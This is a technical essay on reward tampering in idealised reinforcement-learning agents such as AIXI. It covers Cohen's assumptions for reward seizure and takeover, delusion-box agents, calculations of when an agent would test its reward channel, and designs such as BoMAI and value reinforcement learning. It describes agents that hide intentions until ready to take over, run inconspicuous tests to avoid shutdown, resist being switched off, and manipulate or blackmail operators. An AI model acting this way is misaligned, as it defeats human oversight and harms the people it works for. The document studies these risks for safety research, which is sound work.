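Every intervention refutes the hypotheses about links before it and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. An agent that can hold up cards but can't reach the wire will keep giving weight to all three versions of the mechanism, in the proportions the prior set. A chess program has even fewer ways to intervene, since its only actions are moves. In the interview, Cohen wonders whether it could choose its pawn moves to send a message to the people watching, and concedes that this would be tricky.

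How much an agent expects to learn from the card also depends on the prior. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* measures information by the expected fall in the agent's uncertainty. For two deterministic hypotheses at even odds, the agent expects one bit from the card. At a million to 1, it expects only about 0.00002 bits, because it is already almost sure of the result. The same work describes knowledge-seeking agents, which pursue information instead of reward and do learn the value of actions outside their usual policy. AIXI runs the test only if it expects more reward from doing so.

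One of the interview's hosts suggests that the designers could supply the evidence by holding up cards during training and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that this message would also need a physical signal, such as a button that marks a reward as wrong. The demonstration would make the mechanism hypothesis a little longer but wouldn't refute it, because "reward is the number the camera sees, as long as nobody presses the button" would still fit the whole record.

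A small test also doesn't settle what would happen after a large intervention. Once the card has worked, at least two programs fit the result: one in which reward always follows the camera, and one in which it follows the camera unless the agent seals the room, when it follows the box. AIXI will usually prefer the first because it is shorter, so the inference from the card to what would happen if the agent took control of the room still depends on the prior.

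### Rewards that no percept reveals

The card is informative because AIXI perceives its reward. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) studies agents that don't perceive theirs, and gives an example in which no experiment can separate two hypotheses. The agent can take two actions, plus and minus. The world has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. Under one hypothesis, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad one, and under the other the effects are reversed. The agent knows how much each state is worth, but it receives the same observation in every state and never sees the reward.

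The best policy is always plus under one hypothesis and always minus under the other. Since every observation is the same, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every step and the odds never move. If the agent starts at even odds, it expects 1/2 per step whatever it does. With each reward counting 1 per cent less than the one before, the totals are

$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 50 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.99}{1 - 0.99} = 99.5$$

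for this agent and for one that knows from the start which hypothesis is true. No amount of experience closes the gap. The agent isn't stuck in a trap either, because it can move to the good state at any step if it happens to pick the right action.

Kosoy distinguishes a reward that the agent doesn't perceive from one that nothing could reveal. A woman in Dominica who donates to prevent malaria in Africa will probably never see the person she saves, but someone could find out whether that person is alive. If she cared instead about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence made no observable difference, nobody could find out whether it existed. To exclude the second kind of reward, Kosoy defines reward by the observable consequences of the agent's actions, and proves that some experiment then gives an unbiased estimate of it. The experiment may itself reduce the reward. In one example, an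 agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them causes the machinery to ruin them.

Later work on *monitored* decision processes, in which the agent can't always observe its reward, sorts problems in a similar way. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that the agent can't tell apart from the true one. Otherwise it is unsolvable, and it is "hopeless" if every policy is optimal for some such function, as when rewards are never observable. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that even one reward the agent can never observe removes the guarantee of finding an optimal policy. Its fallback is the policy that is best if every such reward has the lowest possible value.

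AIXI can separate the hypotheses more easily, because each percept contains the reward. If Kosoy's agent could see its rewards, it would take plus once, receive 1 or 0, and know which hypothesis was true. Even AIXI can't use an experiment to separate hypotheses that predict the same percepts for every possible sequence of actions. But how it divides its belief between them doesn't affect its choice of action, because each policy has the same expected reward under all of them.

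An experiment can separate the task and mechanism hypotheses. But until AIXI or an accident interferes with the channel, AIXI has no more evidence about which hypothesis is right than Kosoy's agent has about plus and minus.

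## How much the seizure prediction depends on the prior

If an agent already knows that it can write its own reward, it doesn't matter what its past rewards were about. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents in this position. Between the world and an agent modelled on AIXI they place a *delusion box*, meaning any mechanism that lets the agent change its own inputs. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action in the world and a program $d_t$ for the box. The world sends out an observation $o^e_t$, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result:

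$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

The box starts with a program that copies its input, so the agent sees the world as it is. The agent can replace that program with one that outputs a reward of 1 at every step. Because the box is the last step before the agent, the agent will then receive 1 whether its earlier rewards followed the operator's satisfaction or the key she pressed. An agent that is sure of this doesn't need to compare program lengths.

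### Four agents and the delusion box

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in what they maximise and how they weigh the future. For the reward-maximising agent, let $P$ be the probability it assigns to having a delusion box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box earns at least $P$ per step on average. Leaving it alone earns $\bar r$ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

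$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.8 per step from honest work needs to be about 83 per cent sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. If the goal takes ten steps to reach and the box could produce the same observations in three, using the box is worth $2^7$, or 128, times as much as reaching the goal. The agent will use the box once $P$ exceeds 1 in 128. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each input it predicts correctly. Once it assigns more than half its probability to worlds with a box, it programs the box to output a predictable sequence. Both agents have to replace their real observations, so they can no longer observe the world, whereas the reward-maximising agent can overwrite only the reward and still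 observe everything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about the world as it can. A sequence it wrote itself rules out very few, so the agent has a reason to leave the box alone.

| Agent | Does it use the box? | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | Yes | It has explored enough to give the box a high probability |
| Goal-seeking | Yes | The same |
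| Prediction-seeking | Yes | The same |
| Knowledge-seeking | Not consistently | It already knows how its world works |

The agent doesn't know from the start that its actions have two parts. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored until $P$ is as high as the argument needs, and this assumption removes the prior from the argument. They also expect learning agents to end up acting like agents that know their world, but this isn't guaranteed for AIXI. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) reports a proof that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is sure to approach the best achievable reward in every computable environment, even on average over time. An agent with a delusion box may therefore never discover the box, and whether it does depends partly on its prior.

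Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that takes the same action forever and makes the box output 0. If a reward-maximising agent knows its world, it receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the original program survives, so it behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about an agent that can write to the memory location where its reward is stored. That agent's best policy includes waiting for a workable takeover plan before it tampers and stopping people from switching off its computer. This argument also assumes that the agent can tamper, so it doesn't depend on the weight of the mechanism hypothesis.

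### Cohen's six assumptions

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that still has to learn where its reward comes from. In the Hear This Idea interview he numbers its assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It doesn't begin with a large bias against the mechanism hypothesis.
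4. It can test the two hypotheses at a fairly small cost.
5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

Only the third is about prior weight. AIXI meets the first by construction, and for other agents Cohen argues that competence requires it. For example, a program that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, has to use its first few runs of each game to work out what earns points.

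The second assumption gives the agent a reason to resolve its uncertainty. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) supports it for AIXI, arguing that this kind of planning has a built-in drive to reduce uncertainty about the environment. But AIXI gives up reward for information only when it expects to gain more reward later. Cohen doesn't think every advanced agent must satisfy the assumption, and he has designed one that violates it. But he expects that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning would produce agents that satisfy it.

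The third assumption also covers a seemingly separate objection, that training selects agents by their reward without making them want reward. An interview host suggests this, citing Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. A chess program, for example, may simply want to win. Cohen replies that "it just wants to win" and "it is convinced that reward comes from winning" describe the same program, one with an enormous bias towards the task hypothesis. He thinks such a bias is plausible for a narrow task, but less so for an agent that has to keep learning what its current job requires.

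A bias of that size would not rule out power-seeking in every case. Cohen says that if the agent were certain that reward follows the number on the magic box, it would do good by stipulation, but it might still seek power to make sure that things went well. If it were certain that reward follows a person's satisfaction, a takeover would look less attractive, because it might not satisfy her.

The fifth and sixth assumptions are about the world and the agent's abilities, so the seizure prediction depends on them whatever the agent's prior. An agent with no route to lasting control of its reward can't take that control, however sure it is of the mechanism hypothesis. Cohen also argues that partial control would gain the agent little, because an agent that only overwrote its memory cell would have to expect someone to shut it down the next day. Full control would include protection against people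 and even against comets, since an agent that cares about the next million years would act to cut its risk of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. This protection would use energy, some of which people want for growing food, and the sixth assumption implies that people would lose the contest for it. Cohen doubts that slightly weaker AI systems could guard against the agent, because it could offer them maximal reward forever and they would have no reason to refuse.

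The fourth assumption determines how much the third has to carry. The cheaper the test, the less weight the mechanism hypothesis needs.

### Acting without a test

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent puts weight $p$ on the mechanism hypothesis and $1-p$ on the task hypothesis. Honest work brings a reward of 0.8 per step. A seizure brings 1 per step if the mechanism hypothesis is right and 0 if the task hypothesis is right.

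If the agent has to act without testing, the prediction depends entirely on which hypothesis is shorter and by how much. The agent compares $p \cdot 1 + (1-p) \cdot 0$ with 0.8, so it attempts the seizure only if $p > 0.8$. (Ring and Orseau's threshold of 83 per cent is slightly higher because they allow that honest work might receive the full reward of 1 in a world without a box.) A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which correspond to 2 bits, so the mechanism hypothesis would have to be more than 2 bits shorter than the task hypothesis. If it were only one bit shorter, the agent would keep working.

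The prediction also depends on the seizure's chance of success. If a seizure works with probability $s$ when the mechanism hypothesis is true, and otherwise brings 0, the condition becomes $ps > 0.8$. If $s$ is 0.8 or below, no weight $p$ on that hypothesis is large enough. The agent could still wait for a better plan, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests it would.

### A test with a fixed cost

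Now let the agent run a test first, such as the card in front of the camera, and assume that the result settles which hypothesis is right. The test costs $c$ in lost reward, and $T$ steps remain. If the test favours the mechanism, the agent seizes its reward and gains 0.2 per step. If it favours the task, the agent goes back to work and has lost only $c$. Testing is worthwhile when

$$0.2\,p\,T > c, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{0.2\,T}$$

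If $c = 1$, the most reward a single step can bring, and a million steps remain, $p$ has to exceed 5 in a million. The mechanism hypothesis can then be up to 17.6 bits longer than the task hypothesis and still be worth testing, whereas without a test it had to be 2 bits shorter.

| Steps remaining | Smallest weight on the mechanism worth testing | Largest lead for the task at which testing pays |
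|---|---|---|
| 5 | None, since $p$ would have to exceed 1 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.5 per cent | 7.6 bits |
| 1 million | 5 in a million | 17.6 bits |
| 1 billion | 5 in a billion | 27.6 bits |

The first row is Cohen's case of an agent that cares only about its next five rewards. If testing a hypothesis means giving up this much reward, such an agent shouldn't test even a likely one.

Each doubling of the horizon offsets one more bit of complexity. Cohen doesn't specify how much "way more plausible" is, but this relation lets us put a number on it. If the agent has a million steps left, a 30-bit lead for the task is enough to prevent the test, but a 10-bit lead is not. The agent would need about 5.4 billion steps, or 170 years at one step per second, for the test to be worthwhile against a 30-bit lead. Against the 8,320-bit lead in the chess example, the number of steps needed would have more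 than 2,500 digits.

The threshold also rises as the agent has fewer steps left. Hutter's original formula gives AIXI a fixed last step, so a test that is worth running at the start may stop being worth running if AIXI delays it. Waiting never makes a test worth running unless AIXI's beliefs change.

An agent that already receives high reward has less to gain from seizure. If honest work yields 0.99 per step instead of 0.8, the gain per step falls to 0.01, and with a million steps left $p$ has to exceed 1 in 10,000. The largest lead at which the test is worthwhile drops from 17.6 bits to 13.3. If seizure works only nine times out of ten and otherwise yields 0, the expected gain over honest work at 0.8 falls from 0.2 to 0.1, which lowers the largest lead by one bit.

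*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* describes a case where a Bayesian agent tests at first and then stops. One action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent assigns "forever" a probability of 1/2. Each reward counts 10 per cent less than the one before. According to the paper, a single try at the first step raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries at step 100 and gets 0, the probability of "forever" is 102/103, and another try is worth at most about 0.455. The agent then expects more from taking the certain 1/2 from that point on, even though the other action may already give twice the reward.

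With these rewards, an attempt needs at least a 1 in 11 chance of success to be worthwhile. The threshold is this high because the steep discount makes the agent care mainly about the next ten or so steps. If each reward counted only one millionth less than the one before, a chance of about one in a million would be enough.

### A test that could end all later reward

The calculation changes if the test might go badly wrong. Suppose that it costs nothing in itself but carries a probability $q$ of losing all later reward, whichever hypothesis is true. Testing is then worthwhile when

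$$(1-q)(0.8 + 0.2p)\,T > 0.8\,T, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{4q}{1-q}$$

For small $q$, this is about $4q$. The factor of 4 arises because the agent risks 0.8 reward per step to gain 0.2. The horizon $T$ cancels because a longer horizon increases the possible loss and the possible gain by the same factor.

| Chance that the test ends all reward | Smallest weight on the mechanism worth testing | Largest lead for the task at which testing pays |
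|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 17.9 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4 per cent | 8.0 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 4 per cent | 4.6 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 44 per cent | 0.3 bits |
| 1 in 5 | None | None |

For a supervised agent, much of the danger would come from its supervisors. Cohen says that they would turn off an agent that did anything that looked bad, so he expects it to do nothing conspicuous until it is ready to take over. If putting a card in front of the camera gave the operator even a 1 in 10 chance of noticing and shutting the agent down permanently, the two hypotheses would have to be almost equally likely for the test to be worthwhile. An advanced agent might find a less conspicuous test, such as a reflection that looks like an accident. Cohen thinks a brilliant agent can usually come up with an experiment that sacrifices little.

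A high current reward matters more here than it did when the loss was fixed. An agent already receiving 0.99 per step risks 0.99 to gain 0.01, so $p$ has to exceed about $99q$ for the risk to be worthwhile.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* illustrates such a choice with a childhood memory of one of its authors, who wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. The paper notes that, depending on its prior and what it has seen, AIXI may also decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, and considers this reasonable.

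Other agents don't have this choice. A *strongly asymptotically optimal* agent's expected reward is sure to approach the best achievable from its current position in every computable environment. To guarantee this, the agent has to keep trying everything, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that this includes every trap, since a trap might lead to high reward. The cat paper proves that, for any event, such an agent either brings it about or eventually loses the ability to. The event could be the agent's destruction, or the agent covering the camera. So if it stayed able to, such an agent would test the mechanism hypothesis, however little weight the hypothesis had. The proof assumes that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, but a successful seizure would do so. The paper adds that the result holds without this assumption for all existing agents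 of this type.

When a test sacrifices little reward and the horizon is long, moderate differences in complexity barely affect the prediction for AIXI. With a million steps left and a test that sacrifices 1 unit of reward, a 15-bit difference in length between the task and mechanism hypotheses, in either direction, doesn't change AIXI's decision to test. The prior matters again when the task hypothesis has a lead as large as the one in chess, or when the test has a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, in which case a 5-bit lead is enough to stop AIXI from testing. The choice of reference machine can also make the prior matter, because switching from one ordinary programming language to another might shift the lead by hundreds of bits.

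### Hypotheses in which the percepts stop

The probability $q$ depends partly on the prior as well. Some programs in AIXI's sum reproduce the whole history and then stop producing percepts, for instance because they enter an endless computation. No algorithm can identify all such programs, so the mixture has to include them. The probabilities that a hypothesis $\nu$ gives to the next percept can therefore add up to less than 1. After history $h$ and action $a$, the missing amount is

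$$L_\nu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h, a)$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the amount by which the prior's probabilities for the next percept fall short of 1 as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it sees no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that a stream of percepts that stops has the same value to the agent as one that continues with a reward of 0 forever, because expected reward is calculated by adding up the rewards received, and a stream that has stopped adds none.

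A card test can look dangerous to AIXI for this reason even if it is harmless. A program might match the task hypothesis except that it stops when the card goes up. If this exception takes 20 extra bits, the program has about a millionth of the task hypothesis's weight, which makes $q$ about one in a million and limits the task's lead to about 18 bits. Other programs with equally short exceptions would give a reward of 1 forever when the card goes up, but they offset only a quarter of the loss, because the agent can lose 0.8 per step but gain only 0.2.

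Giving a stopped reward stream a value of 0 is harmless as long as rewards run from 0 to 1, because 0 is then the worst possible reward. If we subtract 1 from every reward, honest work yields −0.2 per step, a successful seizure yields 0, and a failed one yields −1. In most of reinforcement learning this changes nothing, because every plan loses the same amount. But a stopped stream still has a value of 0, which is now the best possible outcome. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that knows its world and receives only negative rewards will choose certain death whenever it can. Such an agent has no reason to protect its reward channel, since stopping the stream immediately is worth as much as the most successful seizure. In this example, that is true whatever the weight of the mechanism hypothesis.

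Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program that stops may have failed to make a prediction, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. They propose valuing a policy by its worst case over every way of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations. They do this with the *Choquet integral*, a form of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

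If the possible rewards include 0 and none is negative, the two interpretations give every policy the same value, because the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. They can disagree when 0 is not among the rewards. In an example that Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment, action 1 pays 1 and is safe. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent chooses it there is a probability of one half that the stream stops before the payment arrives. The first reward counts for a half, the second for a quarter, and so on. On the death interpretation, always choosing action 1 is worth 1 and always choosing action 2 is worth

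$$2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{4} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{16} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{64} + \dots = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

so the agent prefers the safe action. On the ignorance interpretation, no missing reward can be worse than 1. Filling the gaps with ones adds 2/3, which brings the value of action 2 to 4/3, and the agent prefers the risk.

The same difference affects the test. Let $m$ be what a stopped stream counts for per step, on the scale where honest work is worth 0.8 and a successful seizure 1. The condition for a risky test becomes

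$$p > \frac{0.8 - m}{0.2} \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

| Range of rewards | Interpretation of a stopped stream | $m$ | Smallest $p$ worth testing if $q$ is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Death | 0 | 4 per cent |
| 0 to 1 | Ignorance, worst case | 0 | 4 per cent |
| −1 to 0 | Death | 1 | Any, since the danger counts as a gain |
| −1 to 0 | Ignorance, worst case | 0 | 4 per cent |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent avoids the danger equally in both ranges. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Another option is to ignore the programs that have stopped and scale up the predictions of the others to sum to 1. The calculation would then omit the danger from stopped streams, leaving only the fixed penalty and any danger from programs that continue with low rewards.

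Experience lowers AIXI's estimate of the danger only if the agent exposes itself to that danger. Martin and colleagues compare a risky world with a version that is identical except that the stream never stops. Each time the agent survives a risk, the safe version gains weight relative to the risky one. If a hypothesis gives every card test a one-half chance of ending the stream, ten uneventful tests reduce its weight by 10 bits relative to the safe version. This happens even if the hypothesis is true, because an agent that dies can't update its beliefs. Over time, AIXI becomes almost certain that it will survive the actions it takes.

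That certainty need not extend to actions the agent avoids. Their example is a world where one action is always safe and the other is like jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps doesn't find out whether the cliff is deadly. Similarly, if AIXI's prior gives enough weight to programs in which holding up the card ends the percepts, AIXI never holds it up, and no number of ordinary rounds will reduce the weight of those programs relative to ones in which holding up the card is harmless.

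## Whether the prior or the objective can be changed to prevent seizure

An agent's designers choose its prior and its objective, so they could try to choose ones that give it no reason to seize its reward. Leike and Hutter showed that the right universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. But designers would have to specify the change without being able to tell which programs are dangerous.

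The most developed attempt is BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, which plans with its single most probable world-model. Cohen and colleagues designed it by changing both the objective and the prior. (The bit counts for hypotheses in this section are again illustrative.)

### A sealed room and a short horizon

BoMAI acts in episodes of $m$ steps and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text on a screen and replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If she presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. She then leaves with whatever she has learned, and the next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

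BoMAI can affect the world outside its room only through what the operator does after she leaves. By then she has given all the episode's rewards, so power over the outside world can't raise them. Cohen and colleagues describe a room that would be sealed well enough: a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers, a Faraday cage, and explosives that destroy everything if the pressure in either vacuum rises. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

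A short horizon without the room would be riskier. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen considers an agent that cares only about the next hour but could break the clock that ends the hour. The designers would then have to ask how long the agent would need to break the clock, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

BoMAI also has a human mentor, who chooses its actions for some whole episodes. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from such an episode. The probability that it does so falls to zero over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would.

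### The reward that the computer has stored

The room makes outside power useless to BoMAI, but this prevents seizure only if BoMAI believes it, and BoMAI learns its beliefs from experience. The computer keeps the episode's rewards in memory, and something could alter that memory after the door opens. BoMAI might therefore believe that its reward is the stored value, and that it could trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes this value. Under this hypothesis, outside power would be useful to BoMAI.

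Until someone alters the memory that stores the reward, only the prior separates the hypothesis that reward is what this memory holds from the hypothesis that reward is what the operator gives. BoMAI uses whichever one the prior favours, even by a single bit. Cohen and colleagues try to settle this with a prior that penalises hypotheses for the memory they use during an episode.

Each hypothesis is a Turing machine with two work tapes, one with only $\ell$ cells and one of unlimited length. The machine alternates between two phases. In the episode phase, it reads BoMAI's actions and outputs observations and rewards, but it can't move along the unlimited tape. After $m$ actions it enters the inter-episode phase, where it can use the unlimited tape but can't output anything until it reads the next action. Almost everything that determines an episode's rewards must therefore fit on the short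 tape, while the machine can update its simulation of the rest of the world between episodes. Cohen and colleagues explain in their earlier paper that a short tape is enough for the true model because the contents of the room have a limited number of possible configurations.

The prior weight of a machine is

$$w(\nu) \propto \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\,\beta^{\,\ell + \log_2 S}$$

where $S$ is the number of the machine's internal states, $N_S$ is the number of machines with that many states, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. The fraction gives simpler machines more weight. The power of $\beta$ is the penalty for memory, and doubling the number of states counts as one extra cell because it lets the machine remember one more bit.

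If two machines have the same number of states and one needs $d$ more cells, the other leads by

$$d \cdot \log_2 \frac{1}{\beta} \text{ bits}$$

With $\beta = 1/2$, each cell adds a penalty of one bit. With $\beta = 1/1{,}024$, each cell adds ten bits, so a hypothesis that needs 50 more cells than another is penalised by 500 bits more. The designers can make this gap as large as they like by lowering $\beta$, without identifying any dangerous programs, provided that the dangerous programs do need more memory.

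There is a reason to think they do. A program in which this episode's reward depends on what happens to the memory later must work out what the operator will do outside, and what will follow, before it outputs the reward. It therefore has to fit part of the outside world onto the short tape, while a program in which reward is what the operator gives has to model only the room.

### Benign models

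Cohen and colleagues call a world-model *benign* if its reward output models some feature $F$ of the real world, and the value of $F$ in an episode doesn't depend on any outside events that depend on BoMAI's actions in that episode. Such features include the operator's satisfaction while she sits in the room, the key she presses, and the value in the memory cell at that moment.

BoMAI's prior is thus meant to exclude only mechanisms that the agent could reach through the outside world. It doesn't favour the task hypothesis over the mechanism hypothesis. With a benign mechanism hypothesis, BoMAI might still flatter or threaten the operator to get her to press the right key, but it would gain nothing from power outside the room.

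The safety result rests on the *Space Requirements Assumption*. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate model of the world. The assumption is that any non-benign model needs more memory than $\mu$ if its predictions for BoMAI's own policy are close enough to the truth over the whole future. Given this, the *Eventual Benignity* theorem states that

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, BoMAI's model is always benign}\big) = 1$$

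The proof combines the assumption with two facts: BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate on-policy, with probability 1, and a small $\beta$ probably stops BoMAI from choosing models that need more memory than the true environment $\mu$. To show the second, Cohen and colleagues blend all such models into one. The chance that the blend's likelihood keeps returning to $c$ times that of $\mu$ is at most $1/c$. If $\beta$ is small enough to give $\mu$ prior odds of more than 1,000 to 1 over the blend, there is less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that BoMAI keeps going back to models in the blend.

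BoMAI cannot keep going back to non-benign models. Any models it kept going back to would be accurate, so by the assumption the non-benign ones would need more memory than $\mu$, and BoMAI has stopped choosing models that need that much.

The theorem gives no figure for how small $\beta$ must be or how many episodes must pass. For earlier episodes, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They argue that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door early ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrated this, and that it would learn this long before it had an accurate model of a world it never observes directly.

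The drawback of a small $\beta$ is that it shifts prior weight from the true model to false models that need less memory, so BoMAI may need more experience to find the true model. The upper bound on how much BoMAI relies on its mentor is inversely proportional to the true model's prior weight, so a small $\beta$ loosens this bound too.

The assumption is also broader than the reasoning about outside events supports. A model whose rewards match nothing a person would recognise counts as non-benign too, and it is less clear why every accurate model of that kind should need extra memory.

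### Evidence from simulated environments

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a simpler claim, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the September 2019 public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks. For each environment, they chose the agent with the smallest network from the neural-network agents that scored above the median. They used the number of variables in the environment's state as a proxy for its size, and the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory.

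| Environment | Variables in the state | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (continuous) | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 64 |
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| Bipedal Walker | 24 | 400 |
| Bipedal Walker (hardcore) | 24 | 1,600 |

Agents in larger environments tend to have wider networks, but the pattern is loose. Walker2d has almost twice as many variables as Acrobot, yet their networks are the same width. The two Bipedal Walker environments have the same number of variables, but one network is four times as wide as the other. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. It leaves out environments where the agent sees raw pixels, as well as several others that had no qualifying agent.

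Testing the assumption requires comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the outside world contains the room. They found no existing data for such a comparison. The widths are also weak evidence about minimum memory, because a programmer picked each one, and a network that plays a game well isn't the smallest program that could predict it.

### Trouble inside the room

An agent that can't profit from outside power can still mislead its operator. BoMAI has a reason to give convincing answers, but they need to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. Cohen and colleagues reply that this failure isn't catastrophic, so people can experiment until they fix it. For example, the operator could use the next episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal. Asked about manipulation in the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen says it would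 be bad, but the damage would be limited to the operator's brain.

"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" treats blackmail as a greater concern. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high reward, and since it doesn't care about the outside world, it would have no reason to call the threat off. The paper answers that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so she can defeat the threat by doing nothing once she leaves. This works only if she really does nothing, and the paper acknowledges that she could serve as BoMAI's agent without knowing it.

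BoMAI's usefulness is also limited. Cohen concedes that any benefit from it has to come through the operator's understanding, so it can't improve the world directly.

### Marking some rewards as invalid

Designers could also leave the prior alone and try to use the training data to lengthen the mechanism hypothesis. Labelled counterexamples, such as the card demonstrations a host suggested in the Hear This Idea interview, would lengthen it slightly, because it would then need an exception for rewards that the designers mark as wrong with a button. Cohen suggests that enough moves like this might make the hypothesis so complex that the agent never considers it, and would like someone to investigate whether that is reasonable.

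Repeating the same demonstration doesn't help much. The program contains the exception only once, so a 10-bit exception adds 10 bits whether the designers press the button once or a thousand times. Adding 180 bits would require eighteen unrelated kinds of exception, and the single rule "unless the designers signal that a reward doesn't count" might replace most of them. But if the two hypotheses had started out equal, even a 20-bit lead for the task hypothesis would be enough that an agent with a million steps left wouldn't expect to gain reward overall from the card test.

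The result also depends on what the agent receives while the button is down. Cohen points out that if the agent receives no reward at all, a hypothesis can predict any number for those steps. "Reward is the number the camera sees" would then still fit the data without an exception that makes it longer.

The designers could instead bypass the camera and send the number on the box by another route. A hypothesis about the camera would then have to describe the change of route, but a hypothesis about the memory cell wouldn't, because the corrected number ends up there like every other reward. Labelled counterexamples can therefore lengthen hypotheses about earlier links in the chain, but not the hypothesis about the last link. An agent that believes the hypothesis about the last link has as much reason as before to seize its reward.

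### Reward as evidence about a goal

A more radical change is to stop using reward as the objective. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats each reward as evidence about an unknown goal. They use "wireheading" to mean an agent tampering with its own reward signal.

In their model, the agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$ of the world. A person with utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues the reward $u^*(s)$. The state also includes the condition of the agent's sensor, which turns this into the reward that the agent observes:

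$$r = d_s\big(u^*(s)\big)$$

If the sensor works, $d_s$ returns the number the person issued, but if the agent has set the sensor to always read 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever that number was.

The agent has a prior $C(u)$ over utility functions. When it observes a reward $r$, it keeps only the functions that assign $r$ to its current state, and it uses those functions to estimate the state's utility. Because they all assign $r$ to that state, the estimate always equals the observed reward. With this update alone, the agent therefore chooses the same actions as an ordinary reward maximiser.

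Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can reach a neutral position or a lost one.

| Utility function | Prior weight | Neutral position | Lost position |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ (the true one) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent does best by losing on purpose and fixing its sensor at 1. The observed reward then rules out $u_1$, and $u_2$ gives the lost position a value of 1. By manipulating its evidence this way, the agent makes an easier goal look like the right one.

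To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent's choice of actions. The agent has two ways to predict a reward. One is $B(r \mid s)$, its ordinary forecast of what the sensor will deliver. The other is $C(r \mid s)$, the total weight of the utility functions that assign $r$ to the state. An action is *consistency preserving* if the two agree for every reward and every state that the action might lead to:

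$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

In the lost position with the sensor fixed at 1, $B$ gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while $C$ gives it only 1/3. The agent therefore can't take that action. For the actions that are left, Everitt and Hutter prove that each one is worth

$$V(a) = \sum_{u} C(u) \sum_{s} B(s \mid a)\, u(s)$$

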